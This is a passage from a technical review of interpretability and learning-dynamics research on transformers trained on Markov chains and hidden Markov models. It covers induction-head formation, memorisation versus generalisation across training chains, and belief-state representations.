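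In a one-layer transformer, the last position can attend to earlier As, but those positions hold no information about what followed them. Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer transformers eight times longer than the two-layer ones, with and without perceptron layers and with two kinds of position encoding. None did noticeably better than the unigram strategy.

### Three stages of training

Two-layer transformers learned the task. Edelman and colleagues used attention-only networks, which have no perceptron layers, and mostly trained them on sequences of 100 symbols from an alphabet of two or three. To see which strategy a network was using, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its predictions and those of each strategy. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

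At first, the networks gave every symbol about the same probability. The loss then fell quickly to the level of the unigram strategy, stayed near it for a long time, and fell quickly again to near the optimum. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same phases at somewhat different times.

The KL curves show that the model's predictions, and not only its loss, resembled those of the unigram strategy during the plateau. During the first drop, the predictions moved closer to both strategies, but much closer to the unigram strategy. Around the second drop, they moved closer to the bigram strategy and away from the unigram strategy. The attention patterns were spread evenly at the start and matched the two-layer circuit by the end.

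It is unclear whether the unigram stage helps the network reach the bigram solution. In the staircase targets studied by Abbe and colleagues, easy terms made harder ones much faster to learn. To test whether unigrams help in the same way, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on a range of two-symbol data. At one end, the next symbol hardly depended on the current one, so unigrams were the best strategy. At the other, both symbols were about equally common in every chain, so unigrams carried almost no information.

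Edelman and colleagues found that transformers trained without the unigram signal learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original distribution. The simpler unigram solution seems to delay learning of the bigram solution. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, because removing the unigram signal also changes which transitions appear in training and how strongly they favor the bigram solution.

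### Why the second layer learns first

To explain the stages, Edelman and colleagues analyse a minimal model with one set of weights for each layer. The weights v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on determine how much the first layer looks at the position itself, one place back, two places back, and so on. A table W determines how strongly the second layer matches the current symbol c with each symbol it finds. Each position s in the sequence so far then adds this amount to the score of its own symbol:

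v₀W(c, xₛ) + v₁W(c, xₛ₋₁) + v₂W(c, xₛ₋₂) + …

The model carries out the bigram strategy if v₁ is 1, every other v is 0, and W's entries are 1 for pairs of identical symbols and 0 for pairs of different ones. If v₀ is the only non-zero v and every entry of W is 1, the model counts unigrams.

Suppose all the v's start equal, and so do all the entries of W. For two symbols and long sequences, the first gradient step raises the entries of W for identical symbols about four times as much as the others. At this point the first layer attends equally to all distances, so it passes on little more than how common each symbol is. That already helps the second layer, because a symbol that is common in a chain also tends to follow itself.

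The first layer learns much less from this step. Its gradient is largest for v₀ and falls smoothly with distance. In a sequence of 100 symbols, the gradient for v₁ is about 2 per cent smaller than for v₀, and at a distance of 50 it is about a quarter as large as for v₀. The gradient therefore does not single out the previous position. If W is still nearly uniform when v₀ is largest, the model is close to the unigram strategy.

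In the second step, W already favours identical symbols, and v₁ becomes the largest of the v's. The reason is easiest to see in chains where A and B follow themselves with the same probability a. Let λ = 2a − 1, which is close to 1 if symbols usually repeat and close to −1 if they usually alternate. The correlation between symbols d places apart is λᵈ, and the network needs to know λ to predict the next symbol. The signal for looking back d places is therefore proportional to the average of λ · λᵈ = λᵈ⁺¹ over all chains. If a is uniform between 0 and 1, the averages are:

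- 1/3 for one place back
- 0 for two places back
- 1/5 for three places back
- 0 for four places back

Repeating and alternating sequences both tend to have the same symbol two places back, so that position can't separate the two kinds of chain. Three places back, a repeating sequence tends to have the same symbol, while an alternating sequence tends to have the other one. The model therefore develops weights for all odd distances before it reaches the solution, although only the previous position is useful in the end. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern of odd distances in real transformers shortly before the second drop in loss, which is fairly specific support for the analysis.

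Other parts of the explanation apply less clearly to transformers. The minimal model can represent the unigram solution but spends little or no time there. The evidence that the second layer learns first is weaker in the transformers than in the minimal model. Edelman and colleagues prove that the minimal model can reach the bigram solution in two gradient steps, but for the second step they replace the training data with symmetric chains close to coin flips.

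### Where the training proofs get their head start

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, follow training until it reaches a solution with nearly optimal loss. Their task is more general than predicting an ordinary Markov chain, in which each symbol depends on the one just before it. In their task, each symbol depends on at most one earlier position, called its parent, which may be any distance back. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities are new each time.

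Nichani and colleagues prove that the first layer learns to attend to the parents. Its gradient at the parent equals a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one symbol reduces uncertainty about another. Information can only be lost along a chain, so no other earlier symbol is more informative about a symbol than its parent. Nichani and colleagues use this to show that the gradient is always largest at the parent, and attention concentrates there. For the symmetric two-symbol chains, their gradient expression also reduces to the average of λᵈ⁺¹.

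In this proof the first layer learns before the second. This order seems to be the reverse of the minimal model's because Nichani and colleagues start the second layer with a small preference for identical symbols, which the minimal model learns in its first step. They train the second layer after the first has finished, and it only has to learn the strength of that preference.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to symbols with several parents. Its transformer has several heads in the first attention layer, followed by a feed-forward network that selects which of the copied symbols to use. The second attention layer then compares the selected symbols with those at the end of the sequence. Chen, Sheen and colleagues train these parts one at a time and prove that the selection converges exponentially fast, the first attention layer converges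 at a polynomial rate, and the strength of the second attention layer converges only logarithmically.

The proofs differ in what training has to discover:

| Analysis | Data | Learned in training | Supplied by the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Two symbols, each depending on the previous one | Matching of identical symbols, then where to look | A simplified linear model and special chains for the second step |
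| Nichani and colleagues | One parent per symbol, with the last symbol redrawn at random | Where to look, then how strongly to match | An initial preference for identical symbols, with most other weights fixed |
| Chen and colleagues | Several parents per symbol | Which positions to use, where each head looks, then how strongly to match | Comparison by similarity and a different starting preference for each head |

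Both longer proofs assume the model is trained one part at a time, but the experiments suggest this isn't essential. Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of a two-layer transformer together and found the same structure, and nearly all the other weights stayed small. Chen and colleagues report similar convergence when they train their whole model at once.

Chen and colleagues' model doesn't always select all the true parents. In the simplest case, where all combinations of symbols are equally common in the long run, it selects the set of positions with the highest value of

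information about the next symbol ÷ (alphabet size)^(number of positions)

The division accounts for exact matches becoming rarer as the model has to match more symbols. With an alphabet of five, adding a position raises the score only if it multiplies the information by more than five. The score doesn't depend on sequence length, so the model may leave out a true parent even when a long sequence contains enough examples to use it.

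### One chain for every sequence

If every training sequence comes from the same chain, the task looks much easier, because the network only needs to store a small table of transition probabilities. The unigram answer also changes, because the long-run frequencies are the same in every sequence and the network can store them as a constant.

*Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work in which shallow transformers trained on Markov chains often ignored the order of the symbols. According to Chen and colleagues, Makkuva and colleagues proved in 2024 that training a one-layer transformer on a two-symbol chain can end at either a global or a local minimum, depending on the initial weights.

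A network that learns only the long-run frequencies can have a much higher loss than necessary. If the symbol changes at 90 per cent of steps, the long-run frequencies are one half each, and predicting them gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol, while the best possible loss is 0.47 bits. In the in-context task, two-layer transformers plateaued at the unigram strategy but eventually moved past it. A network in a local minimum may never do so.

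Ding and colleagues study a different in-context task. The prompt contains many separate sequences from one new chain, and the network has to predict the final symbol of another sequence from the same chain. For a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, they can calculate the best solution if they allow the model more free parameters than it has. Converting that solution into actual attention weights is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. This doesn't show that ordinary one-layer transformers fail, because they don't use linear attention.

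### Chains with a longer memory

The next symbol in a chain of order r depends on the last r symbols. A second-order chain over five symbols has 25 possible contexts, each with its own five probabilities. In a sequence of 64 symbols, each context occurs only two or three times on average.

The two-layer circuit extends to such chains if the first layer has r heads. Each head copies the symbol from a different distance, and the second layer attends to positions where all r copied symbols match the last r symbols of the sequence. Nichani and colleagues construct this circuit and find it in trained transformers. They don't prove that training produces it, because the heads all start out alike and each must learn to copy from a different distance.

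Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with three heads per layer on second-order chains, using sequences of 200 symbols. The predictions were first uniform, then unigram, then bigram, and finally trigram, which uses the last two symbols. Networks with one head per layer never did better than bigram predictions. A single head that attends equally to the last two positions can't distinguish A B from B A, because both have the same average.

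A transformer can also gain a longer memory without more heads. A single head with unequal weights would give A B and B A different averages, and later layers could use the difference. Chen and colleagues report that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed single-head transformers for higher-order chains, with a depth that doesn't grow with the order. The failure in the experiments therefore reflects small two-layer networks under ordinary training rather than a general limit on single heads.

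The gradient calculations also suggest why training pauses at the shorter strategies. In Nichani and colleagues' formula, the gradient on the first layer is multiplied by the strength of matching in the second layer. If the second layer doesn't yet use the symbol from two places back, the first layer gets almost no gradient towards copying it, and if the first layer doesn't copy it, the second has little to match. A network that has learned bigrams can therefore have a very small gradient towards trigrams, although trigrams would lower the loss. Plain parity is similar, because the gradient on each relevant weight depends on the other relevant weights.

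A state-space model could instead keep a running table of counts. When B follows A, the model adds one to the entry for "A, then B" and leaves the others unchanged. This update is linear and multiplies the old counts by 1, so they don't fade. It needs the previous symbol as well as the current one, so an earlier step has to combine neighbouring inputs. A first-order chain over two symbols requires four counts, while a second-order chain over five symbols requires 125. A transformer doesn't need such a table, but it has to keep the whole sequence available for later lookups. Even if a state-space model can hold the table, training may not find it.

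### What to do when exact matches are rare

Raw counts are unreliable when there are only two or three examples of each context. If a context has occurred only once, followed by B, raw counts give B a probability of 100 per cent. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same two-layer circuit can avoid this in two ways.

One way is to make the attention less selective. Suppose each matching symbol multiplies a position's attention by a factor m, so in a second-order chain a full match gets m², a partial match m and no match 1. Take a sequence with the following counts:

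| Symbols that match | Times followed by A | Times followed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| One | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |

If m is 100, the full match dominates and B gets a probability of 93 per cent. If m is 4, B gets 16 + 8 + 10 = 34 out of a total of 76, or 45 per cent. A very large m reproduces exact counting, while a smaller m mixes in evidence from shorter contexts, especially when exact matches are rare.

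Statisticians have long combined short and long contexts in this way for language modelling. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing uses a fixed weight for each context length, while the attention circuit's weights depend on how many matches the sequence contains. The circuit also counts matches with gaps, such as a context that shares only the older of the two symbols.

The other way uses a symbol that appears at the start of every sequence. If this symbol holds an equal share of every letter in the alphabet, attending to it adds the same amount to each letter's count. In the sequence A B A B A A B A, the raw average for B was 3/4. If the start symbol gets twice as much attention as each match, it adds one count to A and one to B. The result is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 4/6, which is the add-one estimate.

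To test whether trained networks do this, D'Angelo and colleagues used second-order chains over five symbols. In one version, they drew the probabilities for each context independently, so a partial match gave no information about the chain's behaviour in the exact context. Transformers without a start symbol spread their attention over partial matches, while those with a start symbol divided their attention between that symbol and exact matches. Both came close to the best possible predictions. Partial matches still helped the transformers without a start symbol because they roughly substituted for the added counts.

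In another version of the task, contexts that ended in the same symbol had similar probabilities. The transformers then mixed in partial matches even when they had a start symbol, and they predicted better than any rule that added a fixed amount to the counts. They also gave more weight to a match on the most recent symbol than on the older one, which fits how D'Angelo and colleagues generated the data. A version of the circuit with only two adjustable numbers did as well as fully trained transformers, including a standard one with perceptron layers, which suggests that the trained networks don't depend on a more complicated method. The attention patterns also agreed with the circuit, but D'Angelo and colleagues don't prove that training finds the circuit's best settings.

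### Choosing which earlier symbol matters

In all these tasks, the positions that matter are the same in every sequence, so the network can learn those positions during training. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) instead keeps the transition probabilities the same and gives each sequence its own lag, the distance back to the one symbol on which the next symbol depends. The network learns the possible lags during training and must infer which one applies to each sequence.

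Suppose each symbol repeats the one at the correct lag with probability 0.9, and the lag is either 1 or 2. In the sequence A B A B A B A B, every symbol from the third onwards matches the one two places back and differs from the previous one. Each of these six symbols is nine times as likely under lag 2 as under lag 1, so together they are 9⁶, or about 530,000, times as likely. The next symbol depends on the A at position 7, so it is A with probability 0.9.

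A network could instead treat this as a general second-order chain and count every context, which would work but waste data. With ten symbols and lags of up to three, a general third-order chain has 10,000 transition probabilities to estimate, even though the only unknown is which of the three lags is correct.

D'Angelo and colleagues construct a three-layer attention-only transformer that makes the choice directly. At each position, the first layer computes the relative probability of the current symbol under each lag, which in the example is 0.1 for lag 1 and 0.9 for lag 2. The second layer averages these values over the sequence, using several heads to keep the lags separate. The third layer attends most strongly to the symbol at the lag with the highest average, and the output layer applies the known transition probabilities to that symbol.

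Three-layer transformers learned the task and had attention patterns like the construction's, while two-layer attention-only transformers failed. The method is not quite ideal because it averages probabilities where the exact calculation multiplies them, but in experiments with long sequences it matched the choice of the most likely lag. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the correct lag has the highest expected average in some simple cases, such as two possible lags, but leave the general case open.

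## When does a network memorise its training chains instead of estimating from the context?

In the in-context Markov task, every training sequence comes from a new chain, so there are no chains to memorise. Suppose instead that the researcher draws K chains before training and generates every sequence from one of them. The sequences are still new at each step, but the chains recur, so the network can store their transition probabilities in its weights and use the context only to identify the current chain. This predicts sequences from the training chains better than counting transitions in the context does, but it fails on new chains. Tests on new chains therefore show which method a network uses.

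### Four ideal predictors

The unigram and bigram strategies don't use the K training chains, so they work equally well on new chains. A network that has stored the training chains can instead weight each one by how well it fits the context, then average their transition probabilities from the current symbol. It can base the weights on how often each symbol occurs (unigram retrieval) or on which symbols follow which (bigram retrieval).

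Take two training chains over A and B. In one, each symbol repeats with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. After the sequence A B A B A, the four predictors give B these probabilities:

| Predictor | Evidence used | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram strategy | Two of the five symbols are B | 43% |
| Bigram strategy | B followed both earlier As | 75% |
| Unigram retrieval | A and B are equally common in both chains, so the counts can't separate them | 50% |
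| Bigram retrieval | Four changes of symbol are 9⁴ = 6,561 times as likely under the second chain | 90% |

Retrieval needs a shorter context than estimation. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain why for a simpler source, which picks one of D fixed distributions and draws every symbol independently from it. On average, each symbol lowers the odds of a wrong distribution by a constant factor, so about log D symbols are enough to identify the right one. Going from 100 distributions to 10,000 only doubles that number. Estimating a new distribution over C symbols involves C − 1 unknown probabilities, and the excess loss after t symbols is about (C − 1)/(2t). Reducing this loss tenfold takes ten times as many symbols.

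The difference is large for Markov chains too. For 128 chains over ten symbols, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) calculated in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that ideal bigram retrieval comes close to its lowest loss after about 100 symbols, and unigram retrieval after about 1,000. The bigram strategy, which estimates from the context, needs about 10,000 symbols to do nearly as well as bigram retrieval.

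### Four phases of training

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) identified the four phases by training two-layer transformers on 4 to 2,048 chains and classifying the networks with two tests. The first test shuffles the context, which changes the predictions of a network that uses transitions but not those of one that uses only symbol frequencies. The second test detects retrieval by giving the network sequences from a new chain and checking whether its predictions are closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains. Each of the four predictors described the network over its own range of K and training time.

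Park and colleagues also modelled the network's output as a weighted average of the four predictors. Weights fitted only on training chains predicted how performance on new chains rose and fell during training. The phases also depended on the network and the data. A network with an embedding four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before the bigram strategy appeared. With only two symbols, where a chain has two free probabilities, the bigram strategy almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

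Gibson and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten symbols, two layers, sequences of 256 symbols and up to a million training steps. They varied K from 8 to 1,024 and compared each network's predictions with the four ideal ones, on both training chains and new chains. All the networks began with the unigram strategy. What came next depended on K:

- With few chains, the network moved to unigram retrieval and then gradually to bigram retrieval.
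- With many chains, it switched abruptly to the bigram strategy.
- In between, it also switched abruptly to the bigram strategy, but later drifted into bigram retrieval and lost its ability to predict new chains.

This last pattern is transient generalisation, which Singh and colleagues had reported in 2023. It reverses the order in grokking, where generalisation comes last. Here retrieval has the lower loss, even on fresh sequences from the training chains, so continued training favours memorisation.

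### The circuit behind each phase

Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later blocks take as input. Gibson and colleagues therefore drew the network as a graph, with an edge from each block to every later one and separate edges for the inputs that set the attention weights. They replaced the signal along one edge with its average over a batch of 512 sequences, which removes any information specific to one sequence, and measured how much the predictions changed. They took the edges with the largest effects as a draft circuit, tested it by cutting all the other edges at once, and refined it by adding or removing edges.

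| Phase | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Unigram strategy | The first attention layer averages all the symbols so far, and the first perceptron layer turns the average into a prediction. |
| Unigram retrieval | The first attention layer computes the same average, and both perceptron layers combine it with the current symbol to produce stored transition probabilities. |
| Bigram strategy | The two attention layers form a statistical induction head, with the first perceptron layer processing the pairs before the match. |
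| Bigram retrieval | The first attention layer copies the previous symbol, the first perceptron layer encodes the pair, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the second perceptron layer combines the average with the current symbol. |

Bigram retrieval depends on the perceptron between the two attention layers. If the code for a pair were the sum of a code for each symbol, its average over a sequence would show only how common each symbol is. The sequences A A B B A A B B and A B A B A B A B would have the same average, although their transitions are very different. A nonlinear code for each pair can give the two sequences different averages.

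Gibson and colleagues call the averaged code a task vector. When they replaced it with the task vector from another chain's sequence, the network predicted the next symbol using the other chain's transition probabilities. This is direct evidence that the vector determines which chain the network retrieves. Linear decoders also identified the chain from the vector much better than they recovered the transition frequencies, so the vector seems to encode the chain's identity rather than a table of counts.

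The exact connections in the retrieval circuit are less certain. They were traced in a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the same circuit performed poorly on its own and needed many more edges. Swapping task vectors still worked in those networks, so the general design seems to carry over even though the detailed circuit doesn't.

### A race between circuits

Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went straight to retrieval, while those trained on more found the bigram strategy. Gibson and colleagues attribute this boundary, K₁, to a race between forming an induction head and memorising the chains. The induction head takes about the same number of steps to form for any number of chains above K₁, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains.

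A small early advantage can determine which circuit a network learns. Suppose the output is a weighted average of two circuits' predictions. Training shifts weight towards the circuit that currently predicts better, and each circuit's gradient is multiplied by its weight. If unigram retrieval predicts better at first and gains 90 per cent of the weight, the induction head receives only a tenth of its full gradient. It may then never form, even though it would eventually have predicted better.

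Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with K = 94, close to the boundary, changing only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, and the others still had none after 50,000 steps.

They also changed how fast the network learns each circuit. Multiplying the gradient on attention to the previous symbol by 0.1 roughly doubled K₁. Feeding the chain's identity into the second perceptron layer, which speeds up memorising, raised K₁ about tenfold. The gradient experiment is the cleaner test because it leaves the available solutions and their losses unchanged. Supplying the chain's identity also removes part of the problem, so it may do more than speed up learning.

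How long the induction head takes to form is only partly understood. In a simplified network without perceptrons, Gibson and colleagues show that two weak statistical biases push training off the unigram plateau. One is that, averaged over chains, the next symbol is slightly more likely to match the symbol just before the current one, which favours looking one place back. For sequences of length N, the theory predicts a waiting time proportional to N/log N. Experiments matched this prediction when the network used a simple position encoding and ordinary gradient descent, but not when it used the rotary encoding from the main experiments.

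### How many chains fit in the network?

Above K₁, Gibson and colleagues measured how long generalisation lasted. They counted the steps from the appearance of the bigram strategy until the training loss fell below that of the ideal bigram strategy, which is possible only if the network has memorised something about the chains. The times fitted

duration ∝ 1/(K₂ − K)², with K₂ ≈ 7,000

Apart from an offset in the fit, generalisation would last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000 as with 1,000. At K₂ the duration becomes infinite.

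A second estimate used the number of chains on which the network clearly beat the ideal bigram strategy. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorised only some of them, and the share fell along a line that would reach zero at about 5,000 chains. The lengthening delay and the partial memorisation were measured, although the shares rely on curves extended to the end of training. The existence of K₂ is a conjecture based on extrapolation. Training loss was still falling slowly in networks trained on many chains, so longer training might lead to memorisation.

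Gibson and colleagues suggest that K₂ reflects limited capacity. This is plausible because a chain over ten symbols has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while the network has only about 91,000 weights. Lack of data is an unlikely explanation. For their simpler source, Cagnetta and Christensen derive that an ideal learner's excess loss is about the number of unknown probabilities divided by twice the number of training symbols. If the same rule holds for Markov chains, a thousand batches of 128 sequences would reduce the excess loss to about 0.01 for 7,000 chains.

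To locate the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model with only the parts needed for bigram retrieval. The number of chains it could usefully memorise grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to a size of about 100 numbers. Removing a hidden layer from the final perceptron cut the number of chains about tenfold, while adding one to the perceptron that encodes pairs made little difference. Recovering the right probabilities from the task vector therefore seems harder than identifying the chain. With a large enough vector and very many chains, this model also learned to predict new chains without an induction head, so the task-vector circuit isn't limited to memorising.

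### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain transient generalisation without referring to circuits. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of one memorising and one generalising predictor. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ · N¹⁻ᵅ · (difference in loss) − (difference in complexity)

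The memorising predictor has the lower loss on training data but is more complex, because it contains a table of all the training sources. Complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, then raising the result to a power β. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term grows with N and eventually outweighs the complexity term, and the network then memorises. More sources make the table longer, so the switch to memorising comes later.

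Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ in each setting. Their formula then predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training, with correlations of about 0.97 for estimating the mix of colours in an urn and for linear regression. It also did well on a classification task. They didn't test it on Markov chains, where it would have to cover four predictors instead of two, but they expect that extension to be straightforward.

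The two accounts agree on much of what happens above K₁. In both, the time until generalisation fades grows faster than linearly with the number of sources, and larger networks memorise more. They differ on at least three points.

The formula doesn't explain why K₁ doubles when the network learns more slowly to attend to the previous symbol, because that slowdown changes neither the loss nor the compressed size of any predictor. Refitting γ might account for the change in speed, but the formula would still give the same answer for every random seed, so it couldn't explain why identical settings led to two different outcomes at 94 chains.

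They also disagree about very large K. Identifying one of 7,000 chains takes only about twice as many symbols as identifying one of 94, so ideal retrieval keeps a clear advantage in loss. The formula predicts that the network will eventually memorise the chains as long as that advantage and the complexity are finite, whereas a capacity limit would prevent this permanently. Very long runs with more than 7,000 chains could test which prediction is right. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues observed the last two transitions later than predicted. They attribute the delay to their learning-rate schedule, but a capacity limit would also cause one.

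The third difference is partial memorisation. A single weight on a predictor that knows every chain should improve predictions for all the chains at roughly the same time. Above about 256 chains, Gibson and colleagues' networks improved on only some of them. The formula summarises the overall trend well, but on Markov chains the evidence favours adding both a race and a storage limit to it.

Transient generalisation may not require competing circuits in every task, however. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found that kernel methods, whose features are fixed, also generalise transiently on in-context linear regression. In that task the generalising solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, so a learner that picks up simple terms first reaches it before memorising. They also trained transformers on 256 regression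 rules, adjusted so that their fourth-order statistics matched those of a Gaussian distribution. With the same number of rules, the network then generalised throughout training. Markov networks do have separate circuits, but the number of chains may likewise be an incomplete measure of how hard they are to memorise.

Circuits can cooperate as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that this cooperation can make one strategy appear temporarily before another replaces it. In the Markov task, the bigram strategy and bigram retrieval both need attention to the previous symbol, so a network that has learned one has already learned part of the other.

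### New chains of an unfamiliar kind

So far, the new chains used for testing have come from the same distribution as the training chains. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, varied both this distribution and the amount of training data. They trained two-layer transformers on 1 to 10,000 chains over 30 symbols. Networks with an embedding of 32 numbers or fewer did not learn to memorise many chains or to estimate new ones. Larger networks memorised the training chains when there were few of them, and only larger networks trained on many chains formed induction heads and generalised.

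A network trained on a single chain still learned to estimate from the context when the chain's symbols were randomly relabelled for every sequence. There are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to relabel 30 symbols, so the network can't usefully memorise the relabelled chains. It did about as well as a network trained on a new chain for every sequence.

Lepage and colleagues then changed how evenly the test chains spread their probabilities. In the training chains, a few transitions usually had most of the probability, and the best estimate added 0.1 to each count. If the current symbol has occurred once before, this rule gives the symbol that followed it a probability of 1.1/4, or 27.5 per cent. For chains with uniformly drawn probabilities, the best estimate adds 1 to each count, which gives that symbol only 2/31, or 6.5 per cent. A network that has learned to add 0.1 will be overconfident on these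 more even chains, and the network's error grew as the test chains became more even. It also did worse on chains with fewer than 30 symbols, and it could not represent more than 30.

Giving the symbols new random codes in every sequence made the network more robust. With four layers instead of two, it could handle chains with more than twice as many symbols as in training, and its error grew less when the probabilities became more even. It was slightly less accurate on chains like those in training, where the ordinary network could use the familiar distribution.

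## What does a network represent when the state is hidden?

In the Markov tasks so far, every symbol in the sequence is a state of the chain. The states of a hidden Markov model (HMM) never appear in the sequence, but they determine the probability of each symbol it emits. To predict the next symbol, an observer has to infer the current state from the previous symbols, and usually can't be certain of it.

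### Belief states

Take an HMM with two hidden states, a and b, and two symbols, A and B. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9, and the symbol matches the state with probability 0.8. The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states, given the symbols seen so far. With two states, one number is enough, so let it be the probability of a, starting at 0.5. If the first symbol is A, Bayes' rule gives

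(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The state may then change, which lowers the probability to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the second symbol is also A, the probability rises to 0.92. When the network predicts the second symbol, it has received only the first, so *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) would compare its activations with 0.74 rather than 0.92.

For someone who knows the HMM, the belief state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. The next belief depends only on the current belief and the next symbol, as in a semiautomaton, but there can be infinitely many beliefs. After one, two, three and four As, the probability of state a is 0.800, 0.919, 0.953 and 0.962, and it keeps rising towards 0.964 without reaching it. Each value leads to a different prediction, so no finite automaton can predict even this two-state source perfectly.

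### A fractal in the activations

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer trained only to predict symbols comes to represent beliefs about the hidden state. Its main data source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. The state persists with probability 0.9, and the symbol matches it with probability 0.85. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each symbol updates the belief in a way that maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. Repeating these maps produces copies within copies, which form a fractal.

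Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer and recorded the 64 activations at the end of its last layer for every possible input of up to ten symbols. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from the activations. Its predictions reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually as the transformer trained. When they refitted the probe to 20 per cent of the inputs, its predictions for the other 80 per cent still showed the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so a linear fit would not produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

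On Mess3, however, a linear formula converts the next-symbol probabilities into beliefs, so a linear probe can't tell which of the two the network represents. They can be distinguished on a second source, which repeatedly emits two fair coin flips followed by their parity. The first flip doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but it helps determine the parity. A network that kept only the next-symbol probabilities after the first flip would therefore lose information it needs one step later.

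On this source, the distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They matched the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The probe needed the activations of all layers together, because no single layer contained the full pattern. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this task without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require the linear representation that training produced.

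### Readable but unused

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They shifted the activations along the probe's directions to install a different belief, and the network's predictions hardly changed.

The cause lies in how ordinary least squares chooses the probe's weights. Its weight on each principal direction of the activations is

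(covariance with the belief) / (variance of the activations in that direction)

If the activations vary by only a millionth in some direction, but that variation correlates slightly with the belief, the probe can multiply this tiny signal by a very large number. The rest of the network doesn't amplify it in this way, so changing it has almost no effect. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight. Testing on held-out inputs doesn't expose the problem, because their activations contain the same tiny signal.

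Ridge regression penalises large weights. A suitable penalty made the probe's decoding error about 42 times as large but cut its steering error by a factor of about 110, and the predictions mostly moved as they should. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that steered best, which favours this result, but the probe's directions were fairly close to those they found by optimising the interventions directly. Both methods gave a visibly distorted triangle, so the near-perfect fractal overstates how precisely the network represents beliefs in a form it uses. The intervention also took place just before the output, on a source where beliefs and predictions are interchangeable, so it doesn't show that the network uses beliefs as distinct from predictions.

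### How attention approximates the update

A recurrent network can update a belief after every symbol, whereas a single attention layer can only add up contributions from earlier positions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what such a layer does on Mess3 sources. The layer starts from the long-run distribution of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each symbol, with smaller corrections for symbols further back.

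In the two-state example, an A that has just appeared raises the probability of a from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. One step later the correction has shrunk to 0.24, and it keeps shrinking by a factor of 0.8 per step. After two As, the sum is

0.5 + 0.3 + 0.24 = 1.04

The correct belief is 0.92, and 1.04 can't be a probability. The separate corrections don't account for the second A being less informative when the first has already made state a likely. In the trained transformers, the activations after attention formed a fractal with this same error, and the perceptron layer then reshaped it into approximately the correct one.

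For Mess3 sources in which the state moves to each of the other two states with probability x, the theory predicts that attention falls by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, and trained networks matched this closely. If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so the theory then requires two heads that push in opposite directions. Networks with one head learned a distorted geometry, while those with two learned the right one. This is stronger evidence than a good probe fit, because the theory predicted where the network would fail. The predicted geometry after attention fitted closely when symbols matched their state with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside that range. The theory also gave the wrong sign for the embeddings at the first two positions.

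Exact updating takes more depth. Each symbol multiplies the belief by a matrix, and the result can be rescaled to sum to one at the end. A transformer can therefore multiply the matrices in pairs, as it does when composing the maps of an automaton. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) prove in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* that about log T transformer layers, followed by a perceptron of similar depth, can do this for T symbols if all the HMM's probabilities stay above a fixed positive value. The matrix products shrink exponentially with T, so the numbers need about T bits of precision.

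### A parity inside an HMM

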